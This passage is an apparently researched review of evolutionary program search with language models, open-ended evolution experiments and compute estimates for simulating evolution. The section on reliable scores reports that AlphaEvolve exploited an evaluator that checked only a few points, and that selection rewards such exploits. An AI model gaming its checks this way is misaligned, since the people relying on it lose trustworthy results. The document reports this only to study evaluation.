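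Its successor, the Huxley Gödel Machine, instead favours parents whose whole line of descendants has done well, because an agent's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. It picks the final winner using a cautious estimate of each agent's success rate, so an agent is less likely to win by luck. For example, with a cut-off at the fifth percentile, an agent that passes 3 tests out of 3 gets an estimate of 0.47, while one that passes 80 out of 100 gets about 0.73.

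*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluators evolve too. In the coding experiments, one agent writes code and another reviews it, and the reviewer's verdicts help decide which coders become parents. The search runs in stages and keeps the same reviewer throughout each stage so that scores within it are comparable. Between stages, a challenger can replace the reviewer if it does better on a fixed set of code changes whose correct verdicts are known. The program then deletes all scores that depended on the old reviewer.

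They tested this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table shows the percentage of held-out tasks each version passed at three reasoning-effort settings. Both searches used the low setting for the coder.

| Reasoning | Standard harness | Evolved with fixed evaluators | Evolved with changing evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8 | 75.0 | 82.1 |
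| Medium | 76.8 | 78.6 | 85.7 |
| High | 83.0 | 82.1 | 85.7 |

Evolving the harness helped most when the model did little reasoning. At the high reasoning setting, the best evolved harness was less than three points ahead of the standard one, so much of the gain could have come from letting the model reason for longer. The evolved harnesses' scores are all multiples of 1/28, so there may have been only 28 held-out tasks. If so, the seven-point advantage of changing the evaluators comes from two tasks. On a second coding benchmark, Polyglot, the advantage was smaller, at 71.7 per cent to 69.9, although the search used fewer tokens.

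These systems improve the software around a language model without changing its weights. An agent that edits its own harness well may become better at further editing, but the model's own abilities would still limit how far it could improve.

### Evolution compared with repeated sampling

To find out whether the evolutionary loop helps, researchers can compare it with repeated sampling, which means asking the same model for many independent programs and keeping the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did this with a budget of $20 per problem. Their evolutionary system was ShinkaEvolve, which is open-source and similar to AlphaEvolve. They also tried an intermediate method, sequential sampling, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their fitness scores.

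The table shows five of their nine problems. It includes AlphaEvolve's published results for reference, but AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
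| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten practical optimization problems, with 50 programs per method. Sequential sampling also beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for machine learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions, but repeated sampling beat it in only two. Building on earlier programs therefore often helps, while the benefit of elaborate selection is much less clear. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem because of the expense, so some individual results may be due to luck.

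Gideoni and colleagues found that how people set up the problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem, an inequality about uncertainty, AlphaEvolve and all three methods they tested lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They then reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the one from search alone.

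Other comparisons are more favorable to evolution. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide the capacity of a mobile phone network. Each method could make 64 proposals per run, using the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Prompting without feedback gained little after the first few proposals, while all three versions of evolution kept improving. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods did not consistently beat both AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve in any domain, though it proposes another simple method as a better alternative to evolution.

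The size of the budget can change which method wins. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary strategies on five tasks, varying the number of runs and the length of each run. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with 40. Papers often report only one run of a fixed length, so their rankings may not hold at other budgets. This also applies to *CodeEvolve* (2025), which reports beating ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open-source system, on six of nine problems under matched conditions.

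Comparing methods by number of proposals can also favour evolution unfairly, because its prompts include earlier programs, which makes them longer and more expensive. Suppose a fresh prompt has 1,000 tokens, a prompt with earlier programs has 9,000, and every answer has 2,000. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, 100 evolutionary proposals cost as much as about 173 independent ones. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) therefore compares the methods at equal token cost.

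Researchers have combined sampling and evolution on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles. A program that solves a puzzle must produce the right output for each of the puzzle's examples, so testing candidates takes little computation. *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) describes SOAR, a system that first samples 3,000 independent programs per puzzle. It then uses another 3,000 model calls to refine the most promising ones, showing the model what each program got wrong. But Gideoni and colleagues note that many of the best program-writing methods for ARC-AGI simply generate many candidates and select the best, as Ryan Greenblatt did in 2024 when he reached 50 per cent with GPT-4o.

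### Training the model during the search

AlphaEvolve's prompts improve as better programs enter its database, but its language model's weights stay the same. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to keep training a language model while it worked on a single problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, generates 512 attempts, uses backpropagation to make the best ones more likely, and repeats this 50 times.

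Ordinary reinforcement learning improves the average attempt, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore weights each attempt by e^(βR), where R is its score and β controls how strongly the method favours high scores. If β is 3, an attempt that scores one point higher counts about 20 times as much. It also borrows from evolution by storing earlier solutions and starting new attempts from the promising ones.

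Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b with OpenEvolve and with independent sampling, allowing 25,600 attempts for each. The table shows their results, along with the best human results and those of a later version of AlphaEvolve, which used other models.

| Method | Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) |
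|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9015 |
| AlphaEvolve, later version | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| Independent sampling | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| TTT-Discover | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

With the same model and number of attempts, gradient training gave the best results on all three problems. Evolution beat independent sampling on the two inequalities but did worse on the Erdős problem, where independent sampling also beat AlphaEvolve. On an A100 graphics processor, TTT-Discover's best program for one standard calculation ran in 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry and 9,220 for the best independent sample.

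The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenEvolve. Its prompts grew so long that many answers hit the length limit unfinished, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues didn't change this because they wanted to stay faithful to the original system. TTT-Discover also used extra computation for backpropagation, so equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal computation. A run cost about $500.

Several papers from October 2026 continue this comparison. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) argues that a model with fixed weights and a constantly updated memory is more efficient than further training. The usual risk of training on reward alone is a loss of variety. *CURIO* (2026) reports that TTT-Discover's programs are less varied than those of a method that also rewards curiosity, at least on the two problems it first examines.

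In *HarnessTTT* (2026), a small, nine-billion-parameter model writes the solutions and stays fixed, while gradient training improves a second model that designs the first model's harness. The small model scored 2.64 on circle packing with this method, compared with 1.17 with OpenEvolve. Evolution did badly with a weak model on a problem that AlphaEvolve had solved well, even though the weak model could write good enough programs in the right harness.

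### Better mutations or a better model?

AlphaEvolve's success may mean that evolution was always a good way to search for programs and only lacked a good source of mutations. Its matrix multiplication result took 15 successive changes, which would be hard to get from one prompt. The phone network experiment also suggests that feedback from earlier attempts helps in a way that more samples from the same model do not.

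According to the other interpretation, most of the gains come from the language model, and the loop is mainly a convenient way to use it many times. Sequential sampling did about as well as ShinkaEvolve without selecting for fitness. Independent sampling alone beat the best human result on the Erdős problem. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions, probably in part because it uses stronger models.

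The evidence favours the second interpretation overall, but the loop seems to matter when a good solution has to be built up in stages. An experiment that tested weak models, strong models and random edits on the same problems, each with and without selection, would give a clearer answer.

In both interpretations, evolution is an outer loop around a model that learned to program through gradient descent, so AlphaEvolve's success doesn't show that evolution could have produced that ability.

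### The need for a reliable score

All these systems need an evaluator that can score thousands of programs without human help, and it should give partial credit. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch each other, they scored the distances between cylinders and got better results than they would have expected from counting contacts.

A search will also exploit mistakes in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve do this when, for example, the evaluator checked only a limited number of points to confirm that a function was positive. Selection makes the problem worse, because a program that exploits a mistake gets a high score and becomes a parent. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* reports that rerunning and checking the winning programs eliminated a headline fivefold improvement and the ranking of methods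 based on it.

Noisy scores cause a similar problem even when nothing is wrong with the evaluator. Gideoni and colleagues used evolution and repeated sampling to design ways of combining several language model calls to answer competition mathematics questions. The winning designs scored more than ten percentage points lower on new questions than on the questions used to select them, and did worse than a simple majority vote. Many had probably won by luck. Retesting the most promising designs on more questions produced a winner that did about as well as a vote over ten answers.

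People can take a long time to get the score right. Google DeepMind says its researchers set up most of their mathematical experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Many kinds of intellectual work have no automatic test. Iacob and colleagues tried to get round this by evolving AI reviewers for scientific papers along with the AI agents that write them. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8 per cent of the papers from this search, compared with 21.8 per cent from a search that used a fixed reviewer and about the same number of tokens. But one member of the panel accepted 2 per cent of the papers and another accepted 81 per cent. The fixed reviewer also accepted AI-written papers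 at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones, until the researchers evolved a stricter reviewer. No human reviewed the papers from either search, so the higher acceptance rate may reflect better science or just a closer match to what AI reviewers accept.

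## Open-ended evolution: whether capability keeps growing

Every search in the previous section optimized a score that people wrote, and such a search cannot improve further once it reaches the best possible score. Natural evolution has no such end point. To reach human-level AI by rerunning evolution in simulation, researchers would need a world in which organisms keep finding new things to be good at. This is roughly what the field means by open-ended evolution.

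### What counts as open-ended

*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) gives an informal definition in which evolution is open-ended if new and surprising organisms and interactions keep appearing, some of them more complex than before. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) notes that open-endedness has no standard measure, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that researchers still do not fully agree on a definition.

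Open-ended evolution differs from optimization towards a fixed goal, which ends when the search reaches that goal. Novelty alone does not make a process open-ended. A program that prints long random strings hardly ever repeats itself, but none of its strings builds on earlier ones.

Growth in complexity is different again. A longer random string is harder to describe but no more interesting, so some measures of complexity are designed to give random strings a low value. The 2016 paper uses such measures to define a "strong" form of open-ended evolution, in which complexity eventually exceeds every earlier level and never drops far, whereas the ordinary form allows large drops.

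None of these definitions includes capability. A simulated world could produce new parasites forever, each adapted to the latest host, without any of them coming closer to intelligence.

### Measuring evolutionary activity

The best-known measures of open-ended evolution come from Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues in the 1990s. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes three of them. Diversity is the number of species or other components in the system. Mean cumulative activity measures how much the existing species have thrived beyond what chance would explain. New activity measures the contribution of species that have recently established themselves.

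Mean cumulative activity can grow even when nothing evolves. If a world has three species with 50, 30 and 20 members, and each would have had about 20 by luck alone, subtracting the luck leaves 30, 10 and 0. Adding these values over ten time steps without change gives totals of 300, 100 and 0, with a mean of 133. After another ten steps, the mean is 267. The test for unbounded evolution therefore also requires new activity, which must always stay above zero while diversity, mean cumulative activity or both grow without limit (*Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, 2022).

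Bedau applied the statistics to several artificial worlds, including Tierra, which Thomas Ray introduced in 1991. Tierra's organisms are small programs that copy themselves and compete for a computer's memory and processing time. None of these worlds fell into the unbounded class, but the fossil record of the past half-billion years clearly did.

Bedau also speculated that the global economy and internet traffic belong in the unbounded class, but a finite record can't prove that growth has no limit. The statistics measure whether new components appear and persist, not what they can do. They also don't show whether new components build on earlier ones, which matters a lot for the growth of intelligence.

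### Avida and the value of simpler functions

Avida, a later world of self-copying programs, lets researchers test whether a difficult ability can evolve without easier ones before it. For *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else. Copying errors changed, added or deleted instructions, and each new program replaced an existing one.

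Programs could get extra processing time, and so reproduce faster, by performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The easiest functions doubled the rate at which a program received processing time. The hardest, EQU, which marks the positions where two strings match, multiplied that rate by 32. The instruction set had only one logic instruction, NAND, and a program must use it at least five times to perform EQU. The shortest EQU program that the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

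| What earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tested more programs on average, 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million, so they did not fail for lack of attempts. The middle row combines 36 versions of the experiment, each leaving a different function or pair of functions unrewarded. EQU evolved at least once in all 36, so no particular simpler function was essential.

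Lenski and colleagues traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step, in a program of 60 instructions. EQU depended on 35 of them, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. The mutation just before had destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared, so a search that accepted only improvements would have missed this route.

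Some readers might object that rewarding useful intermediate steps made the task easy. Lenski and colleagues reply that evolutionary theory requires such steps. That is a good answer if the question is whether complex features can evolve, but an engineer who wants to evolve intelligence still has to find the steps or build an environment that supplies them. The experiment also rewarded only nine functions. A program that performed all nine multiplied its reward by 2²⁵, or about 34 million, and could gain nothing from performing any others.

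### Fifty thousand generations of bacteria

Lenski's laboratory test of continued evolution began in 1988 and is still running. It follows 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in a constant environment. The researchers measure fitness by letting evolved bacteria compete with their ancestor, whose fitness is defined as 1.

The bacteria improved quickly at first and then more slowly, as one would expect if they were approaching a limit. In 2013, Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves with the data from 50,000 generations. One was a hyperbola, which levels off at a maximum. The other was a power law, which slows down but has no maximum:

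fitness = (1 + bt)ᵃ

Here t is the number of generations, and a and b are constants. The power law fitted better, so the data showed no sign of an upper limit.

The returns still diminish severely. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.005, which are close to the values for the bacteria, fitness is 1.74 after 50,000 generations, 2.19 after 500,000 and 2.75 after 5 million. Each tenfold increase in generations raises fitness by about 26 per cent, and doubling fitness takes about 1,000 times as many generations.

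In his doctoral thesis, Wiser (2015) found the same power-law pattern of diminishing returns in digital organisms, in both the simplest and the most complex Avida environments. Language models' prediction errors also tend to fall as a power law in training computation, so the shape of the curve alone doesn't count against evolution.

*The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) reports that the fitness curve alone barely distinguishes between competing explanations for why progress slows. Each mutation may help less in an organism that is already fit, or evolution may use up the most helpful mutations first. Extrapolating to millions of generations is therefore risky. Fitness in a constant environment is also weak evidence of general capability, since the bacteria are mostly getting better at growing in the same flask.

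### Deception and novelty search

A score is deceptive when following it leads away from the solution. In the maze described earlier, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the goal went into dead ends, and rewarding novelty instead solved the problem. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced this approach, called novelty search, to deal with deception.

Their best-known experiment, published in 2011, used the NEAT algorithm to evolve networks that steered a robot through a maze. Novelty search scores a robot by the average distance from its final position to the nearest final positions of other robots, both current and archived. If the two nearest are 3 and 5 units away, the score is 4. A robot that stops in a crowded corner scores close to zero, even if the corner is near the goal.

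The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

| Maze | Runs per method | Rewarding closeness to the goal | Rewarding novelty | Selecting at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 3 | 39 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 2 | 5 | not tested |

On the hard maze, rewarding progress worked no better than selecting at random. Novelty search worked when the maze was closed, partly because the walls left the robots few ways to do something new without learning to steer. But once the robots could leave the maze, it did almost as badly as rewarding progress, because they could always find new places to stop in the empty space outside.

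The results also depended on how the researchers defined difference. When they treated robots equally far from the goal as similar, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. People therefore still give the search useful information by choosing this definition, even when they don't specify the goal.

*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues that a search can cope with deception without explicitly rewarding diversity. The method splits the objective into parts and uses lexicase selection, which considers the parts one at a time in random order and keeps only the best candidates on each. A candidate that excels at one part can therefore survive despite a poor overall score. If this works widely, the difficulty in the maze came from reducing the objective to a single score rather than from having an objective.

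### Keeping many kinds of solution

Novelty search can fill its archive with behaviour that is new but useless. Quality-diversity methods try to find many different solutions that are each good of their kind. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, does this with a grid. For walking robots, one side of the grid might be body height and the other weight, with each divided into ten ranges. Each of the 100 cells holds the fastest robot found so far with that height and weight. The program mutates a robot from one cell, measures the result, and stores it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

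A heavy robot can therefore survive even though light ones are faster, and its descendants may later become the fastest light robots. But people choose the features, and the number of cells is fixed. Once every cell holds a robot that is hard to beat, the search slows down as other searches do. Adding features doesn't help for long, because six features with ten ranges each already give a million cells.

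### POET: evolving the problems too

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a system that creates new problems as it solves old ones. POET evolves obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and pairs each course with a small neural network of about 2,800 weights. It starts with flat ground. When a walker does well on its course, POET can create a mutated copy of the course with wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground. It keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it gives priority to those that differ most from earlier courses.

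POET uses an evolution strategy to train each walker on its own course. It also regularly tests walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another scores higher there. In one run, a walker on flat ground had settled into a crouching gait. A copy of it, placed on a course with small stumps, learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved that copy back to flat ground, further training raised the score there to 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

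To test whether the changing problems had helped, the researchers took courses that POET had created and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same evolution strategy. On five courses, the best of five attempts scored between 13.6 and 39.6 points, when a walker needed 230 to succeed. The walkers had learned to stop in front of the obstacles, because falling would have cost them 100 points.

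A second control trained walkers on a series of increasingly difficult courses leading to the target. This often worked on the easiest of three difficulty levels but failed on the two harder ones. POET solved no courses at the highest level when the researchers turned off transfers between courses.

These controls are good evidence that a varied set of problems can help, but the choice of targets favoured POET. POET needed to solve only some of the courses it invented, while the controls had to solve those same courses. The second control also received only the computation that POET had spent on the target's direct line of ancestors, whereas a full run trained up to 20 walkers at once and took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

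The experiment doesn't show that evolution trains walkers better than gradients do, because the controls also used an evolution strategy. POET evolves the courses in an outer loop, and its developers say any reinforcement learning method could train the walkers inside it.

POET is also limited because it describes every course with a few numbers, each with a maximum, and the walker's body never changes. Its developers acknowledge that it can eventually "max out" the difficulty. *AI-GAs* (2019) adds that the obstacle courses were too simple to produce great diversity.

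### Networks bred in Picbreeder

Searching without a fixed goal may also affect how a network works internally. Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network that took a point's position and returned its colour. A visitor chose one or more of 15 pictures as parents, and NEAT mutated their networks to make the next set. Visitors chose whatever looked interesting and found thousands of recognizable pictures, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

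Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, trained new networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. The new skull looked identical to the original. The researchers then drew the output of every unit in both networks as a separate picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and later units built on it. In the network trained by gradient descent, the units' pictures were disorderly and patchy, and symmetry appeared only in the final layer.

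In the Picbreeder skull's network, varying one weight opened and closed the mouth, and varying another made the skull wink. Varying single weights in the copy usually just distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network represents one idea, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent change together.

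Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same problem, which could limit how well the models generalize and keep learning. For example, GPT-3, which dates from 2020, counted pencils, pens and erasers correctly but miscounted the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. They accept that such errors become rarer as models grow, but argue that the disorder could remain inside a model that behaves perfectly, as it did in the skull network.

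The comparison can't show that evolution produces better networks than gradient descent, because the two methods also had different goals. Picbreeder's visitors could pursue anything, while gradient descent had to copy one finished picture. The visitors also chose every parent, and probably favoured networks whose mutations changed the picture in sensible ways. Kumar and colleagues expect evolution to produce fractured representations too when it pursues a single fixed goal. They describe the pictures as a toy domain and do not claim that Picbreeder's search is superior.

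Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference affects later learning. They used gradient descent to train both kinds of network to change one part of a picture, for example by gradually opening and closing the skull's mouth 30 times, and measured the damage to the rest. The Picbreeder networks showed less damage than the best conventional networks found in a search over sizes, optimizers and other settings.

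Many of the changes came from adjusting a weight in the Picbreeder network, which could have given it an advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore also used an image-editing model to design changes to the skull. The Picbreeder network still forgot less on the two changes they report in detail, though not every attempted change worked equally well. When they painted an arbitrary X on one side of the skull, all the networks forgot a lot.

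Gradient descent could also produce better representations when given one to copy. Lehman and Stanley trained new networks to match the Picbreeder networks' internal structure as well as their pictures, and these forgot less than networks trained to match only the pictures. So the limitation seems to lie in what conventional training rewards, not in the use of gradients. Nobody yet has a general way to get such a structure without a Picbreeder network to copy.

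### Why artificial worlds level off

*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) notes that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. The simplest explanation is that they run out of challenges. Avida's organisms could earn rewards for only nine functions, and POET's gaps had a maximum width. If this explanation is right, richer worlds should keep evolution going for longer.

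Another possibility is that the rules are too rigid. A closed world with fixed, deterministic rules and a finite number of states must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) tested three ways of letting the rules change in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update according to their neighbours. Only rules that depended on the system's own state produced open-ended evolution that scaled. Repetition can't be what stops most artificial worlds, though, because even 100 on-off cells have about 10³⁰ possible states, far more than any run could visit.

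Some researchers think artificial worlds lack particular ingredients for open-ended evolution. The Flow-Lenia paper lists several proposals from earlier work, including large state spaces, interactions between species, and organisms built up in levels, as animals are from cells. Others think open-endedness itself has to evolve, with organisms creating mechanisms, such as language, that make their later evolution more open-ended. The 2025 paper on random Boolean networks associates this view with Pattee and Sayama.

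Some plateaus may also be slow growth that researchers haven't watched for long enough. The bacteria's fitness seemed to be approaching a limit, and researchers needed 50,000 generations of data to argue that it had none. Even so, a simulated world that improved in the same way would need enormous amounts of extra computation for modest gains.

These explanations may all be partly true, and the experiments here don't distinguish between them. The first has the most direct support, since Avida's and POET's designers built in clear limits. Removing those limits wouldn't necessarily produce intelligence, because a richer world also gives evolution more ways to produce variety without increasing capability.

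Recent systems have mainly changed how researchers search for such worlds and what evolution can modify. The Flow-Lenia project uses an automated, curiosity-driven search to find artificial worlds with varied ecosystems, instead of having people tune the settings by hand. This can turn up more promising worlds, but finding a varied collection of them doesn't show that any one world will keep producing more capable organisms.

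Language models have loosened the limits on encoding. POET could change only a few numbers, while the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its agents' code in almost any way. But it still judges those agents by a coding benchmark, and even the Red Queen Gödel Machine's evolving code reviewers have to pass a fixed test.

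## The argument from natural evolution and the computation it implies

Artificial worlds have so far levelled off long before producing anything intelligent, but the natural world did not. Some people conclude that a large enough computer could repeat what happened on Earth. Their argument has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight.
2. It did not need extraordinary luck to do so.
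3. Computers can reproduce the part of the process that mattered.
4. The necessary computation will become affordable.

If all four premises are true, people will be able to create human-level AI by running evolutionary algorithms. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) analyse a version of this argument. They treat the first premise as well established, but the other three are open to doubt.

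The roboticist Hans Moravec made a more modest argument from evolution by comparing intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects were evidence that flight was possible long before people managed it. Similarly, if evolution could produce intelligence without foresight, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too. This argument doesn't depend on how much computation evolution used, but it also gives no reason to choose evolution as the method.

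The argument also needs separate evidence that engineers can match evolution at producing intelligence. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as things that are fairly hard for evolution and fairly easy for modern people. But people still can't build a machine that feeds, repairs and copies itself as a bacterium does. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone confident enough in engineers doesn't need the example of evolution.

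### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computation needed to simulate evolution by counting neurons, because testing how intelligent a candidate is plausibly means simulating its brain. They leave out the long evolution of cell chemistry, since computers run on electricity and don't need a metabolism.

They start with insects. About 10¹⁹ are alive at any time, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10⁵, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Multiplying by ten to cover birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals gives 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people with fewer than 10¹¹ neurons each, or under 10¹⁸ neurons in all.

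They then suppose that a computer replays a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must simulate 10²⁵ neurons at a billion times their natural speed. The table shows how fast the computer must be for different models of a neuron. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for one neuron | FLOP per second for the whole replay |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
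| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Electrically realistic neuron | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ |
| Detailed neuron with many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, but the low end calculated from their inputs is about 10³⁴. Bostrom repeated the published range in *Superintelligence* (2014).

These figures are speeds, in FLOP per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the whole year-long replay would take a total of between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, or as little as 3 × 10³⁸ with the published low end.

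### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the total directly. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra compared several biological yardsticks, or "anchors", for the computation needed to train such a system. The evolution anchor is the largest:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

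The first number is the time since the first animals with neurons, roughly 600 million years. The other two are for nematodes, which are tiny worms. Cotra treats the nematode as the average ancestor because creatures with very small brains have been numerous throughout the history of animals, while large brains are recent. By her estimate, the seven billion people alive when she wrote performed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, close to the 10²⁵ for all the worms, but for most of those 600 million years there were no people.

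Cotra says she spent less time on the evolution anchor than on any of the others, and she gives it a very wide margin of error. She estimates the computation in one human lifetime at only 10²⁴ FLOP, based on a brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds. The evolution anchor is 10¹⁷ times larger because a newborn child already has a brain that evolution produced.

### Counting energy

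*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes another approach, an estimate by Ege Erdil that starts with the energy available to living things. The Earth receives about 4 × 10²⁴ joules from the Sun each year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, and at 3 kelvin this much energy would be enough to erase about 10⁴⁷ bits.

Erdil then divides by several factors:

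- 100, because the Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer than that
- 100 to 1,000, for the number of erasures in one FLOP
- 10,000 to 100,000, because real systems use far more energy than the minimum
- 100 to 1,000, because most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution

He arrives at 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years, though the ranges he gives allow anything from 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁶.

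Ahuja and Schmidt replace the theoretical minimum with the rate at which a human brain or body turns energy into computation. This lowers the total to 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP with the brain's rate and 2 × 10⁴⁰ with the body's. Both are close to Cotra's figure, which is mildly reassuring. But all three estimates cover only what organisms did with their energy, and a simulation may also have to compute what the rest of the world did.

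### The gap to current training runs

The largest AI training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's evolution anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times larger. If the computation used in the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach the anchor in about 20 years.

Growth at that rate would soon become unaffordable. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that Cotra assumed the price of computation halves every 2.5 years. If so, the price would be 256 times lower after 20 years, and spending would still have to rise about 800 billion times. A training run that initially cost $100 million would then cost 8 × 10¹⁹ dollars, several hundred thousand times annual world economic output.

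Energy is another obstacle. Current AI chips perform very roughly 10¹² operations per joule. At that efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take 10²⁹ joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 25,000 years.

Cotra's forecast caps spending on a training run at 1 per cent of US GDP. It also assumes that better algorithms will gradually reduce the computation required, but not below 0.001 per cent of the 2020 level, which would be 10³⁶ FLOP. On the evolution anchor alone, the chance that enough computation is affordable does not reach 50 per cent until about 2090.

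Even that may be optimistic. A commenter on *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that the amount of computer memory a dollar buys has grown by about 18 per cent a year since 2010, while halving the price every 2.5 years would require growth of 32 per cent a year. Over 20 years, that means a 27-fold improvement instead of a 256-fold one. Cotra also based her assumption about algorithms on recent progress in AI, and nobody has shown that simulated evolution would improve as quickly.

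A replay might also take too long however many chips it used, because each generation has to finish before the next begins. If the average generation lasted a year, a computer replaying 600 million years in one year would have 0.05 seconds for each generation. Everything the animals learned during their lives would have to fit into that time.

### How much of evolution a computer could skip

Engineers would not have to copy natural evolution exactly, and much of what it did was irrelevant to intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so natural selection often works against intelligence. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may die before it benefits from its ability to learn. Much selection also acts on other traits, as when parasites and immune systems keep adapting to each other, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring.

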